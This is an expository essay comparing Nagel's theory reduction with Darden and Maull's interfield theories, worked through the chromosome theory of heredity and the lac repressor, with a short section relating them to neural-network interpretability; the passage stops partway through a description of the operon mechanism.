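# Interfield Theories and Mechanism Discovery as Alternatives to Theory Reduction, in Biology and in Neural Network Interpretability

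## Reduction between theories and bridges between fields

Philosophers of science have described two ways that separate sciences become connected, theory reduction and interfield theories. In a theory reduction, scientists derive the laws of one theory from the laws of another, as nineteenth-century physicists derived laws about gases from the mechanics of molecules. An interfield theory states and explains a relation between two areas of research without such a derivation, for instance that the things one of them studies are parts of the things the other studies. *Interfield Theories* (Darden and Maull, 1977) proposed the idea based on three cases from twentieth-century biology. Darden and Maull offered it as an alternative to reduction, which they thought had taken up nearly all of philosophers' attention.

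The two accounts disagree about whether scientists must derive one science from another to join them when both study the same thing at different scales. Heredity is the biological case that philosophers have argued over most. Geneticists crossed plants and flies and counted the offspring, cytologists looked at cells through microscopes, and biochemists took cells apart chemically. Hardly anyone in the debate denies that organisms consist entirely of molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) separates this claim from the claim that knowledge of the larger scale reduces to knowledge of the smaller, so a person can accept the first and still doubt that anyone will deduce the laws of inheritance from chemistry.

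### Nagel's model

In 1961 Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science*, gave the account of reduction that most later writers have either amended or attacked. As a schema it reads:

laws of theory B + bridge laws → laws of theory A

Theory A is reduced to theory B, and the arrow stands for logical deduction. A bridge law, as it was later called, is a statement that links a term of A with a term of B. The schema needs these statements because, apart from trivial exceptions, a term cannot appear in the conclusion of a deduction if it appears in none of the premises. Nagel therefore set two formal conditions. "Connectability" requires a link for every term that A has and B lacks, and "derivability" requires that A's laws follow from B and these links.

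His worked example is the derivation of the Boyle-Charles law for ideal gases, pV = kT, where p is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, T its absolute temperature and k a constant for a given mass of gas. The kinetic theory treats the gas molecules as tiny elastic balls that obey Newton's mechanics. With a statistical assumption about their positions and speeds, one can deduce that pV = 2E/3, where E is the molecules' energy of motion. Mechanics has no term for temperature, so the derivation also needs a bridge law, 2E/3 = kT, which makes temperature proportional to the mean energy of the molecules. Substituting kT for 2E/3 in the deduced equation gives the Boyle-Charles law.

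Nagel argued that the added premise does not state what "temperature" means, since people who give the temperature of a glass of milk are not talking about molecules and may never have heard of them. The premise is either a convention or a factual hypothesis that needs its own evidence, depending on how a textbook sets out the theory. He also thought that few physicists would be impressed by the deduction of one law with the help of one premise devised for the purpose. The reduction of heat to mechanics was important because it connected many gas laws that had stood as separate facts, improved some of them and pointed the way to new ones.

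Three years before Nagel's book, Oppenheim and Putnam's *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* had proposed unifying all of science through reductions of this general kind. Hüttemann and Love, in *Reduction*, describe this picture as a layer cake, in which sociology rests on the biology of organisms, which rests on molecular biology, then chemistry, then physics. At each step, a theory of wholes is reduced to a theory of their parts. Oppenheim and Putnam held that science was moving toward this unity, without claiming that it had been achieved, and that the ideal was worth pursuing.

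A gene is a unit of heredity that passes from parent to offspring and affects some characteristic, such as the eye colour of a fly. A chromosome is a body in the cell nucleus, visible under a light microscope when stained, that carries many genes. Alleles are alternative versions of a gene that can occupy the same place on a chromosome. According to Mendel's second law, an organism with alleles A and a of one gene and B and b of another produces egg or sperm cells with the combinations AB, Ab, aB and ab in equal proportions. Under the model, reducing this law to the chemistry of DNA, the molecule most genes are made of, requires a bridge law of the form "x is a gene if and only if x is M", with M stated in purely molecular terms, and a deduction of the equal proportions from molecular laws. Kitcher (1984) spelled out this demand in *1953 and All That. A Tale of Two Sciences* and argued that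 nobody can meet it.

### What a field is

Darden and Maull traced the trouble to an earlier step, treating a whole science as if it were a theory. They used the field as their unit of analysis instead. A field has a central problem and a domain, the items its members take to be facts bearing on that problem. It also has explanatory goals, which are expectations about what sort of thing will solve the problem, as well as techniques and often a special vocabulary. A field may have its own concepts, laws and theories, but it doesn't have to, and at a given time it may contain one successful theory, several rivals or none. Darden and Maull described four fields in these terms.

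| Field | Central problem | Characteristic techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Cytology | At first, what the basic units of organisms are; after the cell theory, what types of cell there are, what structures they contain and what these do | Microscopy |
| Genetics | Why characteristics show the patterns of inheritance they do | Artificial breeding |
| Biochemistry | How the molecules of a cell interact with one another and with their surroundings | Reproducing the reactions of living things in a test tube |
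| Physical chemistry | How the parts of a molecule interact under varying conditions | X-ray diffraction, mass spectrometry, electron microscopy, measurement of optical rotation |

Genetics also illustrates an explanatory goal. Many early geneticists, though not all, looked for a theory of material units because they expected the solution to take that form. A field's domain grows as the field succeeds. Once geneticists had confirmed Mendel's laws and learned their scope, the laws joined the facts that a theory of the gene had to explain. Similarly, in biochemistry, the Krebs cycle, a loop of chemical reactions in the cell, was first an answer to a question about how certain molecules interact. It then became a fact that raised a new question about how the cycle connects to other reaction pathways.

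A field begins when these elements come together, and historians can often date that beginning. Mendel crossed garden peas and formulated a law about the results, but no continuing line of research followed, so Darden and Maull do not count him as the founder of a field. Genetics emerged between 1900 and 1905, after Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns had independently rediscovered the law and William Bateson had begun to promote Mendel's experimental approach. Darden and Maull's definition of a field does not include university departments or journals, because they wanted to explain changes in ideas and left institutions to sociologists.

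Fields described in this way cannot be reduced to one another, even if the theories inside them can, because reduction means deducing statements from other statements, and a field also includes techniques and aims. Crossing flies and scoring the eye colour of their offspring is a technique, and no set of premises entails it. A geneticist may adopt or drop the aim of explaining inheritance by material units, but cannot prove it as a theorem.

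This argument is sound, but it establishes less than it seems to. When Nagel wrote of reducing a science, he meant reducing its laws and theories. He described a science as a set of statements: theoretical postulates and their consequences, experimental laws, reports of observations, and laws borrowed from elsewhere. He could agree that nobody will ever derive a breeding technique from chemistry and still ask whether someone might derive Mendel's laws from it. In a note, Darden and Maull do not rule out that a theory in one field might follow from a theory in another, and they claim only that their cases contain no sign of it. The dispute therefore depends far more on the cases than on the definition of a field.

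Kitcher agreed with Darden and Maull in rejecting reduction, but he complained that they and similar writers left words such as "field", "domain" and "theory" unexplained, and so never said precisely how classical genetics is related to molecular genetics. The complaint is a little harsh about "field", given the list of elements above. But Darden and Maull concede that they have no test for telling a field from a subfield or a broader science, and they suspect that how finely to divide science into fields depends on the period and the historian's question. This matters because anyone who draws the boundaries widely enough can turn a theory between two fields into a theory within one.

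### How interfield theories arise and what they assert

According to Darden and Maull, three conditions make an interfield theory likely. First, scientists already have background knowledge that connects the two fields. Second, the fields try to explain different aspects of the same phenomenon, meaning only that the scientists of the time believed, with good reason, that they were dealing with one thing. This shared interest is a stronger reason to look for a connection than background knowledge alone. Third, questions come up in one field that its own concepts and techniques cannot answer. Early geneticists, for example, could ask where in the organism the genes were, but breeding experiments give no information about physical location, while microscopes do.

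Under these conditions researchers face the question of how the two fields are related, which belongs to neither field. They can go through familiar kinds of relation, pick the most likely one and make it specific to the case. Darden and Maull acknowledge that they do not examine how scientists judge which relation is most likely, so their account of discovery does not explain the step where most of the thinking takes place. They do list four relations that a theory can assert.

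One field may supply the physical location of something that another field has postulated. The chromosome theory of heredity, for example, places genes in or on the chromosomes. A field may also establish what such a thing is physically. Geneticists had postulated a "repressor" that switches off certain genes in bacteria, and biochemists found that it was a protein. A third relation is between structure and function, as when physical chemists work out the shape of a molecule and biochemists describe its job in the cell. Lastly, the entities of one field may cause the effects that another investigates. In the theory of allosteric regulation, a change in a protein's shape changes its chemical activity. These relations can overlap. Allosteric regulation also relates structure to function, and further work can refine a claim about location into the claim that one thing is part of another.

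An interfield theory performs some or all of five functions:

- It solves the problem that gave rise to it, by introducing a new idea about how the fields are related.
- It answers questions that arose within one field and that the field could not answer alone.
- It directs attention to items in a domain that researchers had known about and neglected.
- It predicts new items for the domain of one or both fields.
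- It opens new lines of research, which may lead to another interfield theory.

Some items on this list apply to reductions as well as to interfield theories. Nagel credited the reduction of heat with leading physicists to new laws. A good record of prediction shows that a connection between two sciences is real and useful, which is compatible with reductionism.

Bridge laws and interfield theories differ more sharply in what their connecting statements allow one to do. A bridge law of the form "A if and only if B" allows one to replace A with B in any law, and so to translate that law into the vocabulary of the other science. Nagel pointed out that a one-way link ("if B, then A") does not permit this replacement, so two sciences can satisfy connectability and still fail derivability. "Genes are parts of chromosomes" is weaker still, since one cannot simply replace "gene" with "chromosome"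 in a law about genes. An interfield theory can therefore link two vocabularies firmly without bringing a derivation any closer. A defender of Nagel may answer that such theories are early versions of bridge laws, and that the derivation will follow once the details are known. Nothing in the 1977 paper refutes that, so Darden and Maull's reply has to be historical. In their cases, the theory served its purpose without a derivation, and afterwards both fields kept their own problems, domains and techniques. They doubted that anyone would say the chromosome theory had reduced either cytology or genetics to the other.

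This led them to propose their own working hypothesis in place of Oppenheim and Putnam's hierarchy. They suggested that the unity of science is a network of fields connected by interfield theories, and that much of the progress of modern biology consisted in adding connections.

They proposed no general analysis of theories, unity or progress, and left it to studies of other sciences to find out how far the pattern extends. They admitted that some cases could be described differently, for instance by saying that the chromosome theory created a third field, cytogenetics, between the original two. They found that description cumbersome but had no decisive argument against it. They also guessed that philosophers see causal links as more reductive than part-whole links, but later work has mostly treated the explanation of a whole by its parts as the typical reductive explanation. The paper also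 doesn't mention that its three main cases are all famous successes, so they cannot show how often two fields met the three conditions and no fruitful theory followed.

The debate over genetics has since died down. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a sceptical consensus, with some dissent, about substantive theory reduction in genetics, and says that attention has shifted to explaining particular wholes by their parts, which requires neither laws nor derivation. Many of these explanations describe mechanisms, which are entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce a phenomenon. Hüttemann and Love regard it as an open question whether such explanations are themselves a kind of reduction. They advise specifying which relation one means instead of asking whether a science is "reductionist". Theory reduction, in the narrow sense of Nagel's schema, is one such relation, and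 has the advantage that one can check whether it holds.

### Weights, activations and behavioural theories

The same question arises for artificial neural networks, where researchers can have all the small-scale facts. A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through a long series of arithmetical steps. Its weights are numbers that are set by training and stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. A behavioural theory generalizes about what the network does without referring to its internals. For example, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use only a language model's outputs to infer a single quantity, which they interpret as a degree of belief. They find that in highly capable models this quantity helps to predict the answers to new prompts.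 To reduce this theory to the weights, one would have to derive its generalizations from the weights and the rules of the network's arithmetic, using bridge laws that specify, for instance, which pattern of activations amounts to a given degree of belief.

Having all of a network's weights does not make this easy. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what researchers understand of how they do it, and they warn that it may widen as models grow. It is also possible to derive a network's behaviour without understanding how it works, by running it on every possible input and recording the results. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared this method with proofs that use some knowledge of how the network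 works. They trained 151 very small networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, then proved from the weights how accurate the networks were. Checking every input established an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent and took about 2<sup>47</sup> arithmetical operations per network. A proof that used some knowledge of the networks' workings took only about 2<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly four million times fewer, but guaranteed only 95.31 per cent. Even shorter proofs, which relied more on that knowledge, guaranteed about 70 per cent or less, because the researchers had to assume the worst about whatever they had not understood.

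In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group, published a method for estimating the average output of a simple layered network directly from its weights, without running it. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method in some cases matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. However, those networks had random weights, and behavioural theories exist only for trained networks. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), identifies trained networks as a key remaining challenge. Even for trained networks, an average output or an accuracy score would be much less informative than a generalization about beliefs.

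In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) instead place the study of network internals in the tradition of biologists who look for mechanisms. They reject the charge that this work is reductionist because, they argue, lower-level mechanisms are no more real or important than higher-level ones. They also argue that behavioural studies should guide the search for mechanisms from the start. This resembles Darden and Maull's picture of two fields, each with its own techniques, that need each other's results.

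Four questions help to tell a reduction from a bridge in any particular case, biological or computational.

1. What could each field not answer alone? If one of them had the means to answer everything, the other was at most a convenience.
2. What relation did the researchers assert: location, physical nature, structure to function, or cause? A bare correlation between two sets of results is none of these.
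3. What did they predict from it, and did the prediction hold? This tests whether the connection is real, and leaves open whether it is a reduction.
4. Did anyone derive a law of one field from the other, or did one field replace the other? A derivation would count in favour of Nagel's account. Replacement would count against Darden and Maull, who held that both fields survive, but it would not by itself support Nagel, because scientists can abandon a theory without having deduced it from its successor.

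## Genes and chromosomes: genetics and cytology, 1902 to 1931

Darden and Maull's first case is the chromosome theory of heredity, which places the genes in or on the chromosomes. Walter Sutton, an American who studied grasshopper cells, proposed it in 1903. Theodor Boveri, a German biologist who worked on sea urchins and parasitic worms, arrived at it independently in 1904. Biologists tested it for nearly three decades, and both the breeders and the microscopists recorded numbers that a reader can check.

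### What each field could not find out

From 1900, breeders had Mendel's account of inheritance. An organism has two factors for a characteristic, one from each parent, and they separate unaltered when it forms gametes (egg or sperm cells, or their equivalents in plants). Half the gametes of a hybrid Aa therefore carry A and half carry a. When two such hybrids mate, a quarter of the offspring are aa, and the other three quarters show the dominant characteristic, which a single copy of A is enough to produce. With two independent characteristics, the 3:1 ratio becomes 9:3:3:1. Breeders had confirmed such ratios many times, but nobody had seen a factor. According to *Mendelian Genetics and Postgenomics* (Allen, 2004), critics thought the factors resembled the many hereditary particles that biologists had invented since Darwin. Breeding could not show where the factors were or whether they were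 material things at all.

By 1900 many cytologists thought that the hereditary material was in the chromosomes. Boveri had observed that the number of chromosomes halves as egg cells mature. In *On the Morphology of the Chromosome Group in Brachystola Magna*, Sutton (1902) concluded from grasshopper cells that chromosomes come in pairs, with one member from each parent. The two separate in meiosis, the cell divisions that produce gametes. He also concluded that each chromosome keeps its identity, which was harder to establish because chromosomes dissolve into a tangle of threads between divisions. *The Boveri-Sutton Theory Links Chromosomes to Heredity* explains that Sutton relied on the same sizes and shapes reappearing at each division, and had no direct evidence that these were the same chromosomes.

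Cytologists had no way to connect a chromosome with a particular characteristic, such as eye colour. Boveri came closest by studying embryos that had lost one or more whole chromosomes, but such a loss changed many characteristics at once. August Weismann had proposed in 1892 that chromosomes consist of hereditary units, but his units were not Mendel's factors.

### Predictions in both directions

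The table lists the properties that Sutton and Boveri matched, plus one that Morgan added later. The first three rows draw on the propositions in Sutton's 1903 paper, which Carr (2022) excerpts, and the rest draw on Darden and Maull.

| Chromosomes | Genes | State of knowledge when biologists made the match |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their individuality through successive cell divisions | Come out of a hybrid unaltered by their partners | Evidence in both fields |
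| Occur in pairs, one from each parent | Occur in pairs, one from each parent | Evidence in both fields |
| Partners separate, and a gamete receives one of them | Alleles separate, and a gamete receives one of them | Evidence in both fields |
| Maternal and paternal members of different pairs mix at random | Genes for different characteristics assort independently | Evidence for genes, prediction for chromosomes |
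| Are few in number | Are many, so some must be inherited together | Evidence for chromosomes, prediction for genes |
| Partners intertwine at points called chiasmata | Genes usually inherited together sometimes separate | Evidence in both fields, but cytologists had neglected chiasmata |

If genes are parts of chromosomes, we would expect the first three matches, because a part moves with its whole. Those matches also suggested the theory, so they could not test it, but the remaining rows could.

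Sutton reported that cytologists had believed that the maternal and paternal chromosomes separate as whole sets. Every organism would then make only two kinds of gamete, and one that had received A and B from its mother and a and b from its father could produce only AB and ab. Mendel's second law requires Ab and aB as well, in equal numbers. If the genes are on chromosomes, the law can hold only if each pair of chromosomes separates independently of the others. Each pair can then separate in two ways, so n pairs give 2<sup>n</sup> kinds of gamete. A fruit fly, with four pairs, can make 16 kinds, maize, with ten pairs, 1,024, and a human, with 23 pairs, about 8.4 million. Cytologists re-examined meiosis and found that the chromosomes are distributed randomly. Darden and Maull cite a 1913 paper by E. E. Carothers on grasshoppers and their relatives as part of the evidence. Such observations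 require a pair whose two members look different, which is uncommon.

The other prediction was about genetics and came from cytology. An organism with four pairs of chromosomes cannot have five genes that all assort independently, because at least two of them must share a chromosome. Sutton and Boveri therefore expected exceptions to Mendel's second law, and breeders found the first in 1906. The fullest evidence came from the fruit fly *Drosophila*, which Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students bred at Columbia University. Morgan and Bridges (1916), in *Sex-linked Inheritance in Drosophila*, reported that more than a hundred characteristics fell into four groups. Characteristics in the same group tended to be inherited together, which geneticists call linkage, while those in different groups assorted independently. The number of groups matched the fly's four pairs of chromosomes, which a geneticist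 who regarded genes only as bookkeeping devices would have had no reason to expect.

Linkage was incomplete, however. Morgan and Bridges described females with two mutant genes on one X chromosome and the normal alleles on the other. A son receives a single X, from his mother, and most sons had both mutant characteristics or neither, but some had only one. When the two mutant genes had come from different grandparents, most sons had only one of the characteristics, and the proportion of exceptions, now sons with both or neither, was the same. This ruled out the idea that mutant genes simply attract each other. Morgan and Bridges inferred that the two X chromosomes exchange large pieces, which they called crossing-over. They estimated that it happens to the X in about 60 per cent of cases, and twice at once in no more than about 10 per cent.

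In 1911 Morgan had already suggested that crossing-over takes place at chiasmata. Cytologists had seen chiasmata but knew of no function for them and paid them little attention. They became a central topic once Morgan connected them with crossing-over, and Darden and Maull use them to show how an interfield theory can change the importance of a known fact. As they note, later work confirmed that chiasmata are places of exchange, but confirmation was slow. Morgan conceded in *The Physical Basis of Heredity* that the crossed threads did not prove an earlier interchange. Around 1930 cytologists still disagreed about whether an exchange produces a chiasma or a chiasma comes first and sometimes breaks. According to *Meiosis through three centuries* (2024), even the experiments of 1931 had no direct bearing on the question.

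### The exceptional flies

Calvin Bridges, Morgan's student, obtained the first decisive evidence for the chromosome theory from flies whose eye color broke the expected pattern of inheritance. A female fly has two X chromosomes, and a male has an X and a Y. White eyes are recessive, meaning that a fly has them only if it lacks the red allele, and the gene is inherited along with the X. A white-eyed mother and a red-eyed father should therefore have white-eyed sons and red-eyed daughters. As Gleason recounts in *Calvin Bridges' Experiments on Nondisjunction as Evidence for the Chromosome Theory*, Bridges found that about one fly in 1,600 was an exception, either a white-eyed daughter or a red-eyed son. Much later, *Reduced rDNA Copy Number Does Not Affect "Competitive" Chromosome Pairing* reported nearly the same rate in a stock with ordinary chromosomes, 5 exceptions among 8,220 offspring.

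Bridges supposed that the mother's two X chromosomes occasionally fail to separate, which he called non-disjunction. An egg then has two X chromosomes or none, and there are four possible results:

- An egg with two X chromosomes and a sperm with an X give XXX, which usually dies early.
- An egg with two X chromosomes and a sperm with a Y give XXY, a white-eyed daughter.
- An egg with no X and a sperm with an X give a single X, written XO, a red-eyed son.
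- An egg with no X and a sperm with a Y give an embryo that dies.

Bridges had predicted from eye colour that certain flies would have an extra chromosome and others would lack one. He then examined their cells under a microscope. The exceptional females always had two X chromosomes and a Y, as The Scientist's *Picturing Inheritance, 1916* reports, and the exceptional males had an X and no Y. A white-eyed daughter's Y must have come from her father, because her mother had none. Each of his sperm carried either an X or a Y, so both the daughter's X chromosomes must have come from her mother, as her eye colour did.

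A son normally resembles his mother in such characteristics and also has her X, so ordinary flies cannot show whether eye colour follows the X or follows the fly's sex in some way unrelated to chromosomes. An exceptional son has his father's eye colour and his father's X, so his eye colour follows the X rather than the usual pattern for males. Morgan and Bridges wrote that there could no longer be any doubt that the X carries these genes.

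Bridges also bred from the exceptional females, and about 4 per cent of their offspring were exceptional too, about sixty times the original rate. He attributed the increase to the extra Y, which disturbs the separation of the X chromosomes. However, *Fitness consequences of sex chromosome aneuploidy in Drosophila melanogaster* (2025) found no exceptional offspring from its XXY females, and calculated that the true rate was probably below about 0.2 per cent. According to *Behavior of Aberrant Chromosome Configurations in Drosophila melanogaster Female Meiosis I*, two X chromosomes that have not crossed over often move together, away from the Y, so the rate could depend on how often crossing over fails in a given stock. The disagreement does not affect what Bridges saw in the exceptional flies themselves.

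### Exchange made visible

Bridges had shown which chromosome carries a gene, but not that chromosomes exchange pieces. Durbano notes in *The researches carried on by Barbara McClintock concerning the crossing-over* that Bateson still counted the lack of microscopic evidence for crossing-over against the theory in the 1920s.

An exchange between the two members of a chromosome pair was hard to observe because they normally look the same. One visible marker does not help, because after an exchange one chromosome still has the marker and the other still lacks it. An observer needs two markers at different places on the same chromosome, and must find them in a new combination. Coe and Kass (2005), in *Proof of physical exchange of genes on the chromosomes*, attribute the twenty years between Morgan's suggestion and its proof to the time it took to find material with two such markers.

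Harriet Creighton and Barbara McClintock, at Cornell University, found it in maize. In one strain, chromosome 9 had a dark knob at one end and a piece of chromosome 8 attached at the other. Between the two lay a gene for kernel colour (C for coloured, c for colourless) and a gene for starch (Wx for ordinary, wx for waxy). Creighton and McClintock (1931), in *A Correlation of Cytological and Genetical Crossing-Over in Zea Mays*, took a plant with the following two versions of the chromosome:

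knob – C – wx – piece of 8

no knob – c – Wx – no piece of 8

They crossed it with a plant whose chromosomes had neither marker. Both of these chromosomes carried c, and one carried Wx and the other wx. They grew 28 plants from the kernels and examined their chromosomes.

| Kernels | Plants | Chromosome 9 from the marked parent |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured, waxy | 3 | Knob and piece of 8, as in the parent |
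| Colourless, waxy | 2 | Piece of 8 without the knob |
| Coloured, ordinary starch | 8 | Knob (in all six plants checked for it) without the piece of 8 |
| Colourless, ordinary starch | 15 | Neither marker in eleven plants; piece of 8 without the knob in four |

The colourless waxy kernels are the clearest case. A waxy kernel needs wx from both parents, so the marked parent must have contributed c and wx together. This was a new combination of genes, and the chromosome also had a new combination of markers. The coloured kernels with ordinary starch are harder to interpret because the other parent could have supplied the Wx. A pollen test could rule this out, but Creighton and McClintock had pollen from only one of the six plants in which they had looked for the knob. Strictly, three plants showed an exchange between the two genes together with an exchange between the two markers. That is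 a small number, though nothing in the results contradicted the conclusion.

Other geneticists noticed this. Creighton and McClintock (1935) answered them in *The Correlation of Cytological and Genetical Crossing-Over in Zea Mays* with data from 261 more plants and four genes between the markers. Their counts are arranged below.

| | Markers in the parental combination | Markers in a new combination |
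|---|---|---|
| Genes in the parental combination | 129 | 23 |
| Genes in a new combination | 8 | 101 |

The 23 plants can be explained by a single exchange between a marker and the nearest gene, which moves the marker and leaves the genes together. The other eight require two exchanges, with the second restoring the original combination of markers. In seven of them, one exchange lay between the genes for shrunken kernels and waxy starch, and the other between the waxy gene and the piece of chromosome 8. Creighton and McClintock gave the usual exchange rates for these two stretches as 21 and 13.7 per cent. If the exchanges are independent, the expected number is 0.21 × 0.137 × 261, or between seven and eight plants. The agreement is only a rough check, because Creighton and McClintock chose some types of plant for examination more often than others.

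Curt Stern, a German geneticist who had worked in Morgan's laboratory, did the equivalent experiment in flies the same year. In his females, one X chromosome had an arm of the Y attached to it. The other had lost its outer half, which had joined the small fourth chromosome, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Curt Stern* (2024). *Cytological proof of crossing over* (2021) identifies the genes he followed as carnation, which affects eye colour, and Bar, which affects eye shape. Creighton and McClintock described his data as much more extensive than their own first set. In *From Crossing-Over to Developmental Genetics*, written in 1969 and put online in 2023, Stern recalls announcing the result at a meeting in Munich and learning from a colleague soon afterwards that the maize paper was already out.

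According to Stern, the two experiments counted against Hans Winkler's theory that genes do not change places. Winkler held that A often turns into a, and a into A, during meiosis, which yields new combinations of genes on chromosomes that look the same as before. He replied that the visible markers might convert in the same way, an argument Stern found ingenious but not very convincing. The experiments did not prove that chromosomes break and rejoin, although many biologists thought for years that they had. A cell might instead build a new chromosome by copying one partner part of the way and then switching to the other. Proof of breakage came some thirty years later, from work on a virus that infects bacteria.

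### Whether either field was reduced

A reductionist can object that the chromosome theory looks like a good start on a reduction, although Darden and Maull did not count it as one. Oppenheim and Putnam wanted to explain wholes by their parts, and biologists discovered that genes, which were hypothetical entities in genetics, are parts of chromosomes, which cytologists could see.

A version of Mendel's two laws can be derived from assumptions about genes and chromosomes, although Darden and Maull do not discuss the derivation. Suppose that each gene has a fixed place on a chromosome, that the two chromosomes of a pair go to different gametes, and that different pairs separate independently. If we ignore crossing-over, it follows that alleles separate and that genes on different pairs assort independently. The second result corrects Mendel's second law by limiting it to genes on different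 pairs. The assumption about fixed places serves as a bridge law, although it doesn't define "gene" in cytological terms.

However, this derives genetics from cytology, and it explains the behaviour of parts by the behaviour of wholes. A gene ends up in a particular gamete because the chromosome that contains it went there. Oppenheim and Putnam's programme needed the opposite, a theory of chromosomes derived from a theory of genes, but geneticists could not provide one. They identified genes by their effects on offspring, and could not infer from these effects why chromosomes pair, twist together or move apart. Genes really were parts of chromosomes, but geneticists knew too little about them to explain how chromosomes behave. This seems the best explanation of why nobody says that genetics absorbed cytology. Darden later came to treat chromosomes as the working entities in this episode.

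Darden and Maull reply that both fields survived, which is true but a weak argument against reduction. Physicists kept measuring the temperatures of gases after deriving the gas laws from mechanics, and Nagel still counted the derivation as a reduction. That predictions ran in both directions is also weak evidence against reduction, because the order in which scientists discover things does not affect which laws follow from which.

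A better reason to resist the word is that the derivation leaves out much of genetics. It doesn't include why red eyes are dominant over white, which characteristics a gene affects, or the rate at which two genes cross over, which geneticists had to find by counting offspring. Cytologists could not have learned any of this from their slides. The derivation covers only the transmission of genes, but the chromosome theory also connected the two fields in other ways.

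In *Conceptualizing the (Dis)unity of Science*, Grantham (2004) builds on Darden and Maull to describe such cases without forcing a choice between reduction and separation. He treats unity as a matter of degree, with two fields becoming more integrated as the connections between them grow in number or significance. Some connections are theoretical, meaning that scientists understand how the things, concepts and generalizations of one field relate to those of the other. Reduction is one such connection. Other connections are practical, as when scientists apply one field's ways of generating hypotheses to the other, or develop methods for combining different kinds of data.

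Grantham regards the two dimensions as largely independent, and chiasmata illustrate this. From 1911 they gave geneticists and cytologists a shared line of research, while the theoretical claim that they mark places of exchange remained in dispute. Bridges made another kind of practical connection when he combined counts of eye colour with drawings of chromosomes. So did Creighton and McClintock, who followed the knob through their crosses as if it were a gene and measured its distance from the piece of chromosome 8 by counting plants. It is harder to say how significant each connection was. Counting the rows in the table of matched properties would not show that the XXY females persuaded Morgan and Bridges in a way that the first three rows could not.

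## The lac repressor: genetics, biochemistry and physical chemistry

The chromosome theory explained how genes pass from parent to offspring, but not how a gene has its effects or why one allele is dominant over another. Darden and Maull's two other cases deal with genes at work inside a cell. The operon theory of 1961 connects genetics with biochemistry, and a 1965 theory of protein shape connects biochemistry with physical chemistry. Both grew out of research on the lac repressor, a protein that keeps the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from making certain enzymes when it doesn't need them. The 1965 theory includes an equation for the behaviour of a whole protein, derived from assumptions about its parts. This makes it a harder case than the chromosome theory for anyone who thinks that biologists connect fields without derivations.

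### Enzyme induction

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. *E. coli* uses the enzyme β-galactosidase to split lactose, the sugar in milk. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *11.2 Discovery of the lac System*, cells produce more than a thousand times as much of this enzyme when lactose is present. Biologists call this increase enzyme induction, and a substance that causes it an inducer.

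One early idea was that the inducer acts on the enzyme itself, for example by activating a precursor already in the cell. Jacques Monod and his colleagues at the Pasteur Institute in Paris tested this by giving cells radioactive amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, before or after adding an inducer. The radioactivity showed that the cells were building new enzyme molecules, the first of which appeared within three minutes. *From enzymatic adaptation to allosteric transitions*, Monod's Nobel lecture (1965), also describes a comparison of many galactosides, compounds related to lactose. Some that the enzyme could not split were powerful inducers, and some that it split easily did not induce at all. The inducer therefore had to act on some other component of the cell. Monod found this hard to accept, and until 1957 he kept trying to save the idea that an inducer must be structurally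 related to the enzyme it induces.

Mutant bacteria gave a better clue. Lactose induces three proteins together: β-galactosidase, a permease that brings lactose into the cell, and a transacetylase of unknown function. Each has its own gene, the first two being z and y. "Constitutive" mutants make all three proteins without any inducer. Since a single mutation changed the production of all three, Monod's group concluded that the mutation lay in a fourth gene, i. They wrote i<sup>+</sup> for the normal allele and i<sup>−</sup> for the mutant one.

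There were two ways to explain the i<sup>−</sup> mutants. They might make their own inducer and so not need one from outside. Monod was drawn to this idea because it would have explained every constitutive enzyme in the same way as the inducible ones. Or the normal i gene might make a substance that blocks enzyme production, and the mutants might lack that substance. A cell with both alleles would show which explanation was right. If i<sup>−</sup> cells make an inducer, this cell should produce enzyme all the time, and if i<sup>+</sup> cells make a blocking substance, it should not. However, a bacterium normally has only one copy of each gene.

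### The 1959 cross

Bacterial mating avoided this problem. A "male" cell slowly injects its chromosome, but not its cytoplasm (the rest of the cell's contents), into a "female" cell. Arthur Pardee, an American biochemist spending a year in Paris, worked with Monod and the geneticist François Jacob to follow the genes as they entered. They mated i<sup>+</sup>z<sup>+</sup> males with i<sup>−</sup>z<sup>−</sup> females without an inducer. Neither parent could make β-galactosidase under these conditions, because the males needed an inducer and the females had no working z gene.

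The mated females began to make the enzyme at full speed almost as soon as the z<sup>+</sup> gene arrived. After about an hour they stopped, and they started again only if the experimenters added an inducer. In the reverse cross, with i<sup>−</sup>z<sup>−</sup> males and i<sup>+</sup>z<sup>+</sup> females, the cells never made the enzyme without an inducer.

Both crosses produce cells with the same four alleles, but the cytoplasm differs because it comes from the female. An i<sup>−</sup> female has no blocking substance when the new genes arrive, so the z<sup>+</sup> gene works freely until the i<sup>+</sup> gene has made enough of the substance to block it. An i<sup>+</sup> female already contains the substance. The other explanation, that i<sup>−</sup> cells make their own inducer, fails because an i<sup>−</sup> female would then have gone on making the enzyme. Pardee, Jacob and Monod called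 the product of the i gene a repressor and suggested that an inducer works by inhibiting the repressor.

Monod and his colleague Melvin Cohn had discussed this possibility earlier, without taking it too seriously, as the "theory of double bluff". After the first results of the cross were in, but while their meaning was still uncertain, the physicist Leo Szilard proposed the same thing at a seminar in Paris, and Monod changed his mind. He later thought he had been blind. Years before, he had found that the amino acid tryptophan stops cells from making an enzyme that produces tryptophan. This was the first known case of repression, but he had interpreted it as support for the theory that constitutive cells have an internal inducer.

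### The operon theory

If a repressor exists, it must act on something. Jacob and Monod combined the two in the operon theory of 1961, which describes a mechanism with four steps:

1. The i gene produces the repressor, which spreads through the cell.
2. Without an inducer, the repressor binds to the operator, a site next to the z gene. The cell then cannot copy z, y and the transacetylase gene into messenger RNA, the working copy from which it builds proteins.
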